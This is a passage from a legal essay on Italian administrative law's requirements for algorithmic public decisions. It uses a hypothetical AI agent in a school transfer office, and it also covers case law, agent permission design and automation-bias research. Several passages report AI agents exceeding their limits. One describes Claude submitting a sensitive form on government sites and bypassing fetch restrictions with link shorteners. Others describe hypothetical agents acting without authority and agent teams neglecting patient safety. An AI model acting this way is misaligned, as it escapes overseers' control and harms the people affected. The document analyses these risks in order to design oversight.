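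If the agent wrote that Dario's hardship was only moderate because the specialist's certificate was missing, the expert could add the certificate and replay the grading step many times. If the grade usually rose to serious, that would support the stated reason, and the dispute would then be about whether ten days was a fair deadline. If it stayed at moderate, the office would have given Dario a reason that did not determine its decision, and he could ask the court to annul the grade on that ground.

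## Imputability and the duty to trace a decision to a public authority

To challenge a decision, Dario has to know whose it was. In paragraph 12 of judgment 8472, the Council of State set two minimum guarantees for every public decision that uses an algorithm, knowability and imputability (*imputabilità*). Imputability means that the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power, and that this body must be able to check whether the software's choices and results are logical and lawful.

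### What the court required

In paragraphs 14.1 to 14.4, the court said that the authority must be able to check the software's results. This keeps the choice with the body that the law has empowered and makes it possible to identify who is responsible, which the court thought was in the interest of both the administration and the public. Drawing on the EU data protection regulation's limits on fully automated decisions, the judges concluded that there must always be a "centre of imputation and responsibility" able to verify the algorithm's decision.

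Imputability therefore combines a legal link between the authority and the decision with the authority's ability to check that decision. A signature or letterhead can establish the link, but the ability to check is harder to secure. The ministry treated the 2016 transfers as its own, but an authority that cannot explain a result is badly placed to check it. The court decided the case on opacity alone, so it did not have to say how thorough the check must be.

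In paragraph 14.3 the judges quoted the European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017. It defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. It also warns that if robots can decide autonomously, traditional rules will not be enough to establish who must pay for the damage they cause. The court settled the matter in advance by requiring that the final decision always belong to the legally competent authority, partly so that the traditional rules on responsibility can still apply.

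The resolution was a strange choice for this case because it is not binding, concerns compensation rather than public power, and describes a kind of autonomy the placement program did not have. The court's conclusion does not depend on the resolution, since the principle of legality already requires a public decision to come from the body the law has empowered. But the quoted definition fits an AI agent quite well, because an agent carries out its choices in the outside world.

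### Attribution, the official in charge and liability

Lawyers often use "responsibility" for three separate questions. One is attribution, or whose act a decision is. If the school office holds the power to assign posts, an assignment is the office's act, so a teacher can ask a court to annul it without finding out who or what prepared it.

Under Law 241/1990, the head of each unit assigns every procedure to an employee and is the official in charge of the procedure until then. The court said in paragraph 16 that a machine cannot fill this post without express legislation, so if the school office named only its AI agent, the head of the unit would be in charge. Parliament could change this, but under paragraph 14.4 the final decision would still have to belong to the competent authority.

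The statute also requires that when someone other than the official in charge takes the final decision, that person must give reasons for departing from the official's findings. This rule could give an agent's work extra weight. If the official simply adopts the agent's findings, the head of the office can accept them with a signature but has to write an explanation to reject them.

Liability determines who pays for damage. Article 28 of the Constitution makes officials directly liable for acts that violate people's rights, and extends their civil liability to the public body. Roberto Cavallo Perin and Gabriella Racca apply these rules to AI in a chapter of *Il Diritto dell'Amministrazione Pubblica digitale* (2025), edited by Cavallo Perin and Galetta. Racca reports that only 800 of more than 100,000 damages claims over unlawful administrative acts succeeded over twenty years. For most people,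 then, attribution matters more than liability, because it lets them have the decision annulled.

### The Australian letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An official in Hobart, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men, typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters and did not read the finished letter before it was sent. In it, the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which had a copy of the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

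In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The two judges conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but they thought such cases would be rare. The court also refused to let Pintarich add arguments he had not made at first instance, based on contract and estoppel (a doctrine that can stop people going back on statements others have relied on).

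Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view, Celantano would still have made a decision if he had dictated a letter, received a wrongly typed version and signed it without checking, and using the template was no different. Kerr pointed out that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, and wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

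On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office considers the majority's test consistent with earlier cases. Legal scholars have been more critical. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thinks the ruling calls into question how far traditional doctrines still suit the digital age, and *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

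Kerr's approach is better for AI agents. Someone had at least written the tax office's template beforehand, but an agent composes new text for each person, and the school office's agent sends it without an official reading it. If every decision required a person to reach a conclusion, the agent could grade hundreds of teachers without the office having decided anything.

The majority's ruling is narrower than it first appears, because the tax statute allowed the office to cancel this interest only if it was satisfied of certain matters, and the judges noted that nobody had been satisfied of them. Parliament can also remove the need for human thought. Kerr cites the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision can count as the agency's own.

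### What each approach means for someone who relied on the result

The lack of a human conclusion protected the Australian tax office, but in Italy it would count against the authority, because judgment 8472 requires the authority to take responsibility for the decision and to be able to check it. If a school office tried to escape an inconvenient assignment by arguing that no official had considered it, the office would be admitting a breach.

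The Italian approach helps people who challenge a result more than people who have relied on one. A teacher who is happy with a post may lose it if a rival shows that the office could not check the process. The office can also annul its own unlawful decisions under Article 21-nonies of Law 241/1990, though only within a time limit and after weighing the interests of the people affected. Someone in Pintarich's position in Italy would have a decision to defend and some protection against its withdrawal, but no guarantee of keeping the benefit.

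The Australian test could occasionally help someone the software has treated badly. Dario might argue that nobody has yet decided his request, so the office must still consider it. But the same argument might leave him with no decision for a court to review.

### A promise, an unauthorised action and a delegated task

Suppose the agent's email had also promised Dario the Lecce post if he sent the certificate in time. He pays a private clinic for a quick appointment and gives up his flat, but Carla still gets the post. The email came from the office's account through a tool the office had chosen, so the office cannot treat it as a stranger's message. But the email only promised a future decision and did not assign the post. Enforcing that promise would take the post from Carla, who did nothing wrong, whereas in Pintarich's case no competitor stood to lose.

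Dario's better claim is for the clinic's fee and the cost of moving. He could base it on the duty of good faith between citizens and the administration in Article 1 of Law 241/1990. The office would be in a weaker position if the email had told him he already had the post. In the basic version the agent also sends the real notices, and a teacher might not be able to tell them from an email like Dario's. The office should therefore announce beforehand which document contains the final decision and how teachers will receive it.

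An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the websites in the report belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified each agency. It then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). These incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but they do not show how often an agent in a public office would do so.

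If the school office's agent wrote to the hospital in Dario's name to get the certificate, the office might argue that its instructions did not allow this. Accepting that defence would make an office less responsible the worse it controlled its software. Racca takes the sounder view that the administration normally bears the risk of a malfunction, since it should be able to correct occasional faults. She adds that the authority may in turn sue the producer whose system failed.

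The answer changes if the agent uses a power that the office does not have. Suppose its access to social security records let it cancel the disability benefit of Dario's father. The school office has no power over benefits, and the social security institute has not exercised its own. The case resembles Kerr's example of a dog catcher who issues a tax demand, which Kerr thought people could safely disregard. The cancellation would probably be void in Italian law too. But if the payments stopped, the school office might still owe compensation, even though no authority had validly decided to cancel the benefit.

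Delegation to another system is the hardest of these cases. The office's agent might send the medical papers to a contractor's agent, which returns the word "moderate", and the head of the office might then sign the list. If the contractor keeps no record of how its agent reached the grade, nobody in the office can check it, and the decision fails the second half of the court's test even though its formal link to the authority looks intact. The office also cannot delegate the grading itself unless the law allows it.

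In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that agents spread a decision over many steps, scatter the evidence and blur who is responsible. He assessed how well four kinds of system could supply six types of information needed to reconstruct a decision. Rule-based programs fully supplied five, while agents fully supplied none. He applied his own framework on paper and did not test actual agents, so the result for agents is best read as a warning about those not designed to keep such records.

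### How teams of agents lose sight of the whole task

Dividing work among agents can also change how they behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at no more than 1,000 dollars. It could not do both, so the results showed which goal the agents had favoured.

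In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

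The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained once they took these behaviours into account:

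| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage that remained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

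The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file. The document set out safety requirements for the whole system and seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them check more. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy. Neither peer review nor a rule that coders must report safety concerns to the manager closed the gap. A likely reason is that a coder who never runs the whole program has little to report.

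The results of a second task supported this explanation less. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it only for Opus 4.7. All the models also came from one company. The study is therefore good evidence that how a model behaves when working alone does not predict how it behaves in a team, but weaker evidence about why.

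Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps to its assigned task may be following instructions sensibly. A public body has good reasons to limit what each agent may do, but one agent could then set Dario's deadline and another could read the certificates, each exactly as instructed, without either detecting that the hospital needs three weeks. Someone has to oversee the whole procedure. A lead agent might help, but the authority would still need a person who could check the lead agent's work.

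### Mandates, identities and permission limits

The school office could start by giving its agent a written mandate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation to an agent as a contractual relationship that defines who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. The mandate could authorise the agent, until the transfer round ends, to request missing documents on behalf of the official in charge, allowing at least 30 days to supply them. It could forbid the agent to promise posts or write in anyone else's name. It should also cite the legal power behind each task, which would have exposed the lack of any power over benefits.

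The agent also needs its own identity. If it searches the population register with an employee's password, the register will record a search by that employee. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that tie an agent to its human or organisational owner, so that auditors can trace an action back to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates this lasting tie from the agent's permission to act, which expires after a fixed time or when the owner withdraws it early. The office could then stop the agent after its first bad email and still show who was responsible for it.

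When agents delegate to other agents, each transfer of authority needs limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys methods for restricting the authority passed to each agent and keeping those restrictions in place while the work continues. The school office could let the contractor's agent read one medical certificate for one purpose, without letting it access the registers or involve a third system.

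Existing technology only partly meets these needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most authorisation methods for agents come from web applications and human users, and that agents have recently become able to grant permissions to themselves and other agents. The main exception it identifies is a payment protocol in which the user signs a mandate that a payment service can verify.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a method that would suit a public office better. Before a transaction goes through, the system checks the agent's authority against the same organisational record used for human delegates. Public bodies already have rules on who may sign what, so the office could add the agent to an existing scheme. *Mandato* (2026) would have an official sign the mandate electronically in a form that European law recognises, and would link the log entries cryptographically so that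 tampering can be detected. Its evaluation is still at the planning stage.

Even limits that ordinary software enforces need testing. In some incidents Anthropic reported, Claude used link-shortening services to get around restrictions in its own web-fetching tool.

Together with full logs, these measures would show who authorised the email to Dario and whether the agent had stayed within its mandate, but not whether "moderate" was the right grade. An office could have a complete chain of signatures leading to an official who has no means of judging the result, and it would then have only a legal link between the official and the decision.

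### Blame without control

The official in charge did not build the model, cannot see why it produces one letter rather than another and may have hundreds of requests to handle. Critics can fairly object that naming her lets everyone else blame her. The supplier can say she approved the result, and her superiors can say she should have noticed the mistake.

Dario's remedies do not depend on blaming the named official. He can have the assignment annulled without proving that any official was at fault, and Article 28 lets him claim compensation from the public body as well. The office names an official mainly so that Dario can write to someone who can act on his request.

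The official's own liability is a separate matter, which Cavallo Perin ties to how the authority has organised the work. Officials are liable if they apply an unreasonable standard or apply a standard unreasonably. Otherwise, the body that wrongly defined the standard is liable, or the contractor if a contractor defined it. Racca suggests recognising an "excusable digital error" for officials who follow the results of a digital inquiry or an AI assistant.

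If officials were broadly excused for following the software, agreeing with it would be their safest course. Cavallo Perin limits this excuse by treating it as a personal error to follow a result that is manifestly unreasonable in the particular case. The limit is sensible, but it assumes that the official has the time and the documents to notice such a result.

The office should therefore give the official it names only duties that she has the power to carry out. She should be able to change the mandate, lengthen a deadline, refuse the agent a tool, obtain the supplier's records and switch the agent off. If nobody in the office has these powers, the authority cannot verify its software's decisions as paragraph 12 requires. The objection then becomes a ground for annulling the decision, and the office should bear the consequences instead of the official.

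## Non-exclusivity and the required human contribution

The official in charge may have all these powers and still play no part in Dario's case. In paragraph 15.2 of judgment 8472, the Council of State therefore added the principle of non-exclusivity (*non esclusività*). The decision-making process must always include a human contribution able to check, validate or overturn the automated decision.

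### What the wording requires

"Able to" could mean that an official must look at every result, or only that someone must be in a position to do so. The court's next sentence favours the stricter meaning. In it, the court equates the principle with the engineering term "human in the loop" and explains that the machine has to interact with a person to produce its result. On that description, the machine should not produce a result until a person has acted.

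Engineers use "human on the loop" for a looser arrangement, in which a system runs by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the basic version of the school-office agent, staff are on the loop at most, since they can only read its log.

Although the court joined "check", "validate" and "refute" with "or", an official who could only validate results would add nothing. She needs the power to refuse a result and enough information to know when to use it.

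In paragraph 15.3 the judges also described an acceptable algorithm, in passing, as one that is not the only reason for the decision. Taken literally, this would require more than checking, since an official who checks a result and agrees with it still has no reason of her own. Such a requirement would make little sense for sorting teachers, where the order of scores may be the only lawful reason for giving someone a post. The court probably did not mean to create a separate requirement.

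In judgment 8472, the court did not explain how much checking is enough and made no finding on whether any official had looked at the transfer results.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The court derived non-exclusivity from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision if it rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An assignment to a school in another region clearly has such effects. The article allows three exceptions:

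- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Under any exception, decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

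A school office would find it hard to use these exceptions for hardship grades. According to the regulation's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when they deal with a public authority. Automation is also hardly necessary for the teachers' employment contracts, because officials could grade the claims themselves. The remaining exception requires a specific law, which would also have to cover the medical certificates.

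The Council of State cited the general rule in Article 22 of the GDPR but not its exceptions. The court's principle is therefore stricter than the article, since it requires a human contribution "in every case". The disputed transfers took place almost two years before the regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018, so the ministry could not have breached it. The judges were using Article 22 as evidence of a general principle. That is legitimate, but it leaves open whether Parliament could set the principle aside by statute. That depends on whether the principle also has a basis in the Italian Constitution.

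### The reference to Loomis

The court mentioned "Loomis vs. Wisconsin" in a single clause to show that non-exclusivity matters worldwide. That name refers to a petition that the US Supreme Court declined to hear in 2017. The reasoning is in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case that arose from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk. The trial judge referred to the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the rating properly because the developer treated its method as a trade secret.

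The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This rule is closer to the formula in paragraph 15.3 than to the one in 15.2.

State v. Loomis gives the Italian principle only modest support. A human judge sentenced Loomis, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether a program may act alone. The court also tolerated the kind of secrecy that judgment 8472 rejects. It required judges to give reasons besides the risk score, but a judge persuaded by the score can usually find some.

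### How to reconcile human control with the praise of automation

Eight months before judgment 8472, the same court wrote in judgment 2270 that the Constitution even calls for mass sorting without human intervention. The court left that remark out of judgment 8472, but paragraph 9.2 repeats most of the earlier praise for automation and encourages computer procedures that lead "directly to the final decision". That encouragement is in tension with the human contribution that the same judgment requires.

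One solution is to place the human contribution at the beginning. Aristide Police argues that defining an algorithm amounts to exercising discretion in advance, which is close to Ferrara's account of judgment 2270. On this view, people make their contribution when they write the rule, and the program can then run alone. This fits judgment 2270 but not paragraph 15.2, because nobody can overturn an automated decision before the program has produced it.

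Stefano Rossa, in a chapter of *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale* (2026), edited by de Belvis, places the human contribution at the end of the procedure. Software may carry out some or all of the procedure, but an official "in flesh and blood" must issue the final act, take responsibility for it and be free to depart from the software's result. This closely follows paragraph 15.2. It is harder to reconcile with a procedure that leads directly to the final decision, unless the official has very little to do when the law fixes the result.

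A third solution is to let the official's task vary with the type of activity. When a program sorts teachers by score, the court's concern about carelessness is a good reason to keep officials from adjusting the order by hand. They can still correct a wrong score or a faulty rule, and withdraw the list if the program has misapplied the law. The court's interim order in the 2015 hiring case had already required corrections of this kind. When the authority has to weigh interests, an official must do the weighing as well as correct errors. This reading explains both judgments best, although it appears in neither.

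### What the reservation of humanity protects

Italian scholars discuss the principle under a broader name, the reservation of humanity (*riserva di umanità*), which is also the title of Gallone's book on the limits of automated administration. Gallone bases it on the Constitution. Article 97 refers to the powers and responsibilities of officials and requires competitive examinations for public jobs, Article 98 places public employees at the exclusive service of the nation, and Article 28 makes officials personally liable. Gallone also relies on Article 2, which protects the inviolable rights of the person, and argues that leaving people to the decisions of software alone would sacrifice their dignity.

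The constitutional provisions on officials are weaker evidence than they look. The constitution took effect in 1948 and refers to human officials because there was no alternative at the time. The provisions show that public bodies need people who answer for them, but not that a person must handle every file.

The argument from dignity is stronger for some decisions than for others. A teacher whose father is ill may reasonably feel degraded if no person considers her letter. It is less clear that she is degraded when a program correctly ranks 80 points above 60. It may be more degrading if an official signs a pile of letters without reading them.

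Ragone argues in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* that legitimacy in a constitutional democracy depends on being able to attribute a decision to someone who can give reasons for it and answer for it. Rossa puts more weight on protecting the people affected, including rivals who would lose from the decision. If the principle only protects the individual, the law could perhaps let her waive human involvement or ask for it later, but her consent cannot replace human involvement if it is a condition for using public power at all.

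In judgment 1895/2026, which ANCI Marche quotes in lecture slides, TAR Lazio held that automated procedures cannot leave out the reservation of humanity. It based this on equality, the right of defence and impartial administration under the Constitution, and on the duties in Law 241/1990 to give reasons and let people take part. The slides add that the principle concerns how an authority exercises a power, not whether it has the power, and that a court can annul an act that breaches it.

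These foundations help to settle whether the reservation covers bound activity. The better view is that it does, but requires less of the official there. Those who would exempt bound activity can say that a human has nothing to decide and can only introduce mistakes. But the law fixes the result only once the facts are known, and the record of those facts may be wrong. A teacher whom the program has credited with 60 points instead of 80 needs someone who can correct the figure. The Council of State also announced non-exclusivity in a case about posts that the ministry assigned by objective criteria, which would be odd if the principle did not apply to such cases.

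### When a score is already the decision

An authority can try to satisfy the non-exclusivity principle by having an official sign at the end. The EU Court of Justice made this harder on 7 December 2023 in its ruling on SCHUFA, a large German credit agency (case C-634/21).

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had assessed her. It told her the score and outlined its method but did not reveal how it weighted her data. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA's scoring.

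The EU court disagreed. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender would usually be unable to explain the score and the agency could refuse to explain it by claiming it had made no decision. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies without people having to invoke it.

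The school-office agent's hardship grade can count as a decision under the same reasoning. The sorting program uses the grade automatically, and in the variant an official only confirms the resulting list. If she almost never changes a grade, the grade determines who goes to Lecce, even though she signs the list. The comparison is closest when a contractor's agent returns the word "moderate", because the office then depends on an outside assessment that it cannot explain. When the office runs the agent itself, the gap in protection is smaller because Dario can direct all his questions to one body. A court might therefore distinguish that case, but the broad meaning of "decision" would still count against the office.

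The EU court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. If the official confirmed 597 of 600 grades, she might have copied the agent, or the agent might have been right in all those cases. It would be more useful to know what documents she had, how long she spent on each case and whether she could have explained the three changes.

A signature still has a purpose, which Rossa illustrates with a case about a pupil who had to repeat a school year. The family's lawyer had cited judgments found by an AI tool, but they concerned unrelated matters such as planning law and reception centres. In judgment 3348/2025, TAR Lombardia held that signing made the lawyer responsible for the text no matter who or what had drafted it, and that he had a separate duty to check the results, which he had not met. The tribunal sent its judgment to the bar association.

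### Which of the agent's steps are decisions

Italian courts have begun to distinguish uses of AI that support an official from uses that replace her judgement. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Appalti* reports that a regional tribunal allowed the official in charge of a tender to use AI for research and references to case law, provided that she made the evaluation and the decision herself. ANCI Marche's slides cite TAR Marche judgment 758/2026 in connection with the reservation of humanity, and quote a passage alleging that an authority used AI without declaring or checking it. But according to the slides the authority won, so the passage is probably the losing company's argument and is poor support for annulling an act because of undeclared or unchecked AI use.

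The distinction between research and evaluation is a useful start, but an agent can move from research into evaluation without issuing anything that looks like a decision. The table applies the distinction to the six steps in the school office.

| Step | Is it a decision? | What a human needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Not normally, but a misread score can settle the case | Correct the extracted facts |
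| Asking for documents by a deadline | Not in form, but a short deadline can settle the case | Set or extend the deadline |
| Searching registers | No, it is research | Correct outdated or mismatched records |
| Grading hardship | Yes, if the list follows the grade | Read the evidence and choose the grade |
| Assigning posts | Yes | Check the rule and withdraw a faulty list |
| Sending notices | No, but the time for going to court starts to run | Hold the notices back |

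Italian law generally does not let people challenge a preparatory step on its own unless the step already harms them or blocks their case. Otherwise, they challenge the final act and cite the earlier defect as a ground. That rule works if someone can later see what happened at each stage. It also means Dario probably could not have challenged the agent's email in court when it arrived, although the email did more to determine his result than anything the official later signed.

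Suppose the official in the variant takes her task seriously and opens both files. Carla's contains a diagnosis, while Dario's contains a vague letter, a request for a certificate and no reply within the deadline. "Moderate" looks like a reasonable grade, so she confirms it. She misses the problem despite reading everything in the file, because she does not know that the hospital needs three weeks. An official who had handled the case from the start might have learned this from a phone call.

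The official's approval of the final act is therefore sufficient only if she can also question how the file came about. She would need to see the deadline, the date of Dario's last message and any documents the agent asked for and did not receive. She would also need time to reopen the case, since the power to overturn the list is of little use if the staffing database closes that evening.

### Approval of each step, approval of the final act and review on request

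A hypothetical example illustrates how much human work each possible arrangement would require. An office receives 600 requests, 90 of which claim hardship, and its AI agent averages 12 actions per request.

| Arrangement | Work for officials | Would it have helped Dario? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 7,200 approvals, or 120 hours at one minute each | Perhaps, if the official questioned the ten days |
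| Approve the final act after reading each file | 600 files, or 100 hours at ten minutes each | Only if the file showed that the deadline was too short |
| Review on request after the notices | 30 complaints, or 30 hours at one hour each | Yes, but only after Carla had received the post |
| Approve the standard deadline once and every hardship grade | 90 grades, or 30 hours at 20 minutes each, plus the deadline | Yes, if the standard allowed at least three weeks |

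Approving every action comes closest to a literal human in the loop, but it spreads the official's attention over thousands of register searches that hardly ever matter. She would see the email to Dario for a minute, between two routine queries, and might well let it through. Experiments also give reason to doubt that people reliably catch a system's errors, even when reviewing its output is their main task. The court required a human contribution to the decision-making process, which an official can make without approving each search.

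Reviewing decisions only on request takes less work because most people do not complain. Article 22 accepts such review as a safeguard, but only where one of its exceptions already allows an automated decision. French law also allows human involvement to be left to an appeal in some cases. Judgment 8472 does not appear to allow this. If the notices have gone out and the posts have been reassigned, the process has produced its result without any human contribution, and a right to complain does not change that for teachers who never use it.

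The harm from a late review also depends on the type of decision. If a program wrongly refuses someone a certificate, an official can issue it a week later and nobody else loses anything. But Lecce has only one vacancy, and by the time Dario's complaint succeeds, Carla may have rented a flat there and another teacher may have taken her old post. Competitive procedures therefore need human review before the result takes effect.

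The office could satisfy the doctrine with reasonable effort by having people make the judgements the agent would otherwise make. An official would set the standard deadline before the round begins and approve any departure from it. She would read each hardship claim and grade it before seeing the agent's suggestion, so that she forms her own view. A conventional program would then sort the posts without anyone adjusting the order.

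For the sorting itself, the office could publish a provisional list, show each teacher the facts and grade behind the result, and allow 15 days for objections. An official would decide the objections before issuing the final list. Review on request would then be part of the decision-making process, as paragraph 15.2 requires. Even if nobody had caught the ten-day deadline, Dario would have seen on the provisional list that his certificate was missing and sent it in, and the official could have changed his grade while the post in Lecce was still vacant.

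## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems

A provisional list gives an official the chance to correct Dario's grade, but she still has to notice that it is wrong. The Council of State asked for a human who could overturn an automated decision, and it assumed that this person would do so when necessary. Researchers have tested that assumption for decades and often find automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

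In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look legitimate. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The two findings are compatible, because an official may trust wrong advice from either an algorithm or a person.

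### Checking the work of an agent

The evidence closest to the school office's situation comes from people reviewing an AI agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible test in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke a written requirement. All participants were warned in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

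In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant checked something beyond the compulsory test, so laziness does not explain the unfixed defects well. But many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task the code ignored refunds, and the surest test was to enter a charge with an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases and understood it in 30. They rarely suspected that they had failed. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

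An official who reads Dario's whole file can fail in the same way, by checking the grade against the documents without questioning the ten-day deadline.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The 39% is not a general success rate, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes seemed low.

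A detailed log may not help reviewers much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a technology company could read every step, watch the browser and take control. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

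The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the school office should take this last observation seriously because its agent writes a justification beside every grade.

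### Checking a single suggestion

Officials also check simpler things, such as a score that the agent has copied from a form. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules in the instructions to see. If officials follow the same pattern, they are more likely to spot a miscopied score than a hardship grade that misapplies the criteria.

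Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no consistent difference, but it was worth only 75 pence.

Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

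Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. DecenTrialz, a trial directory, lists 44 participants. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT suggestions that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for colleagues with error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups could consult AI, so the trial measures the effect of erroneous suggestions but cannot show whether doctors do better without AI.

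### Overruling the system in the wrong cases

Reviewers can also disagree with a system too often. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this for the EU's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

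About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women when deciding alone, but those given the generic model favoured men. But even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices with or without a model. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to overrule the system and complained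 that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

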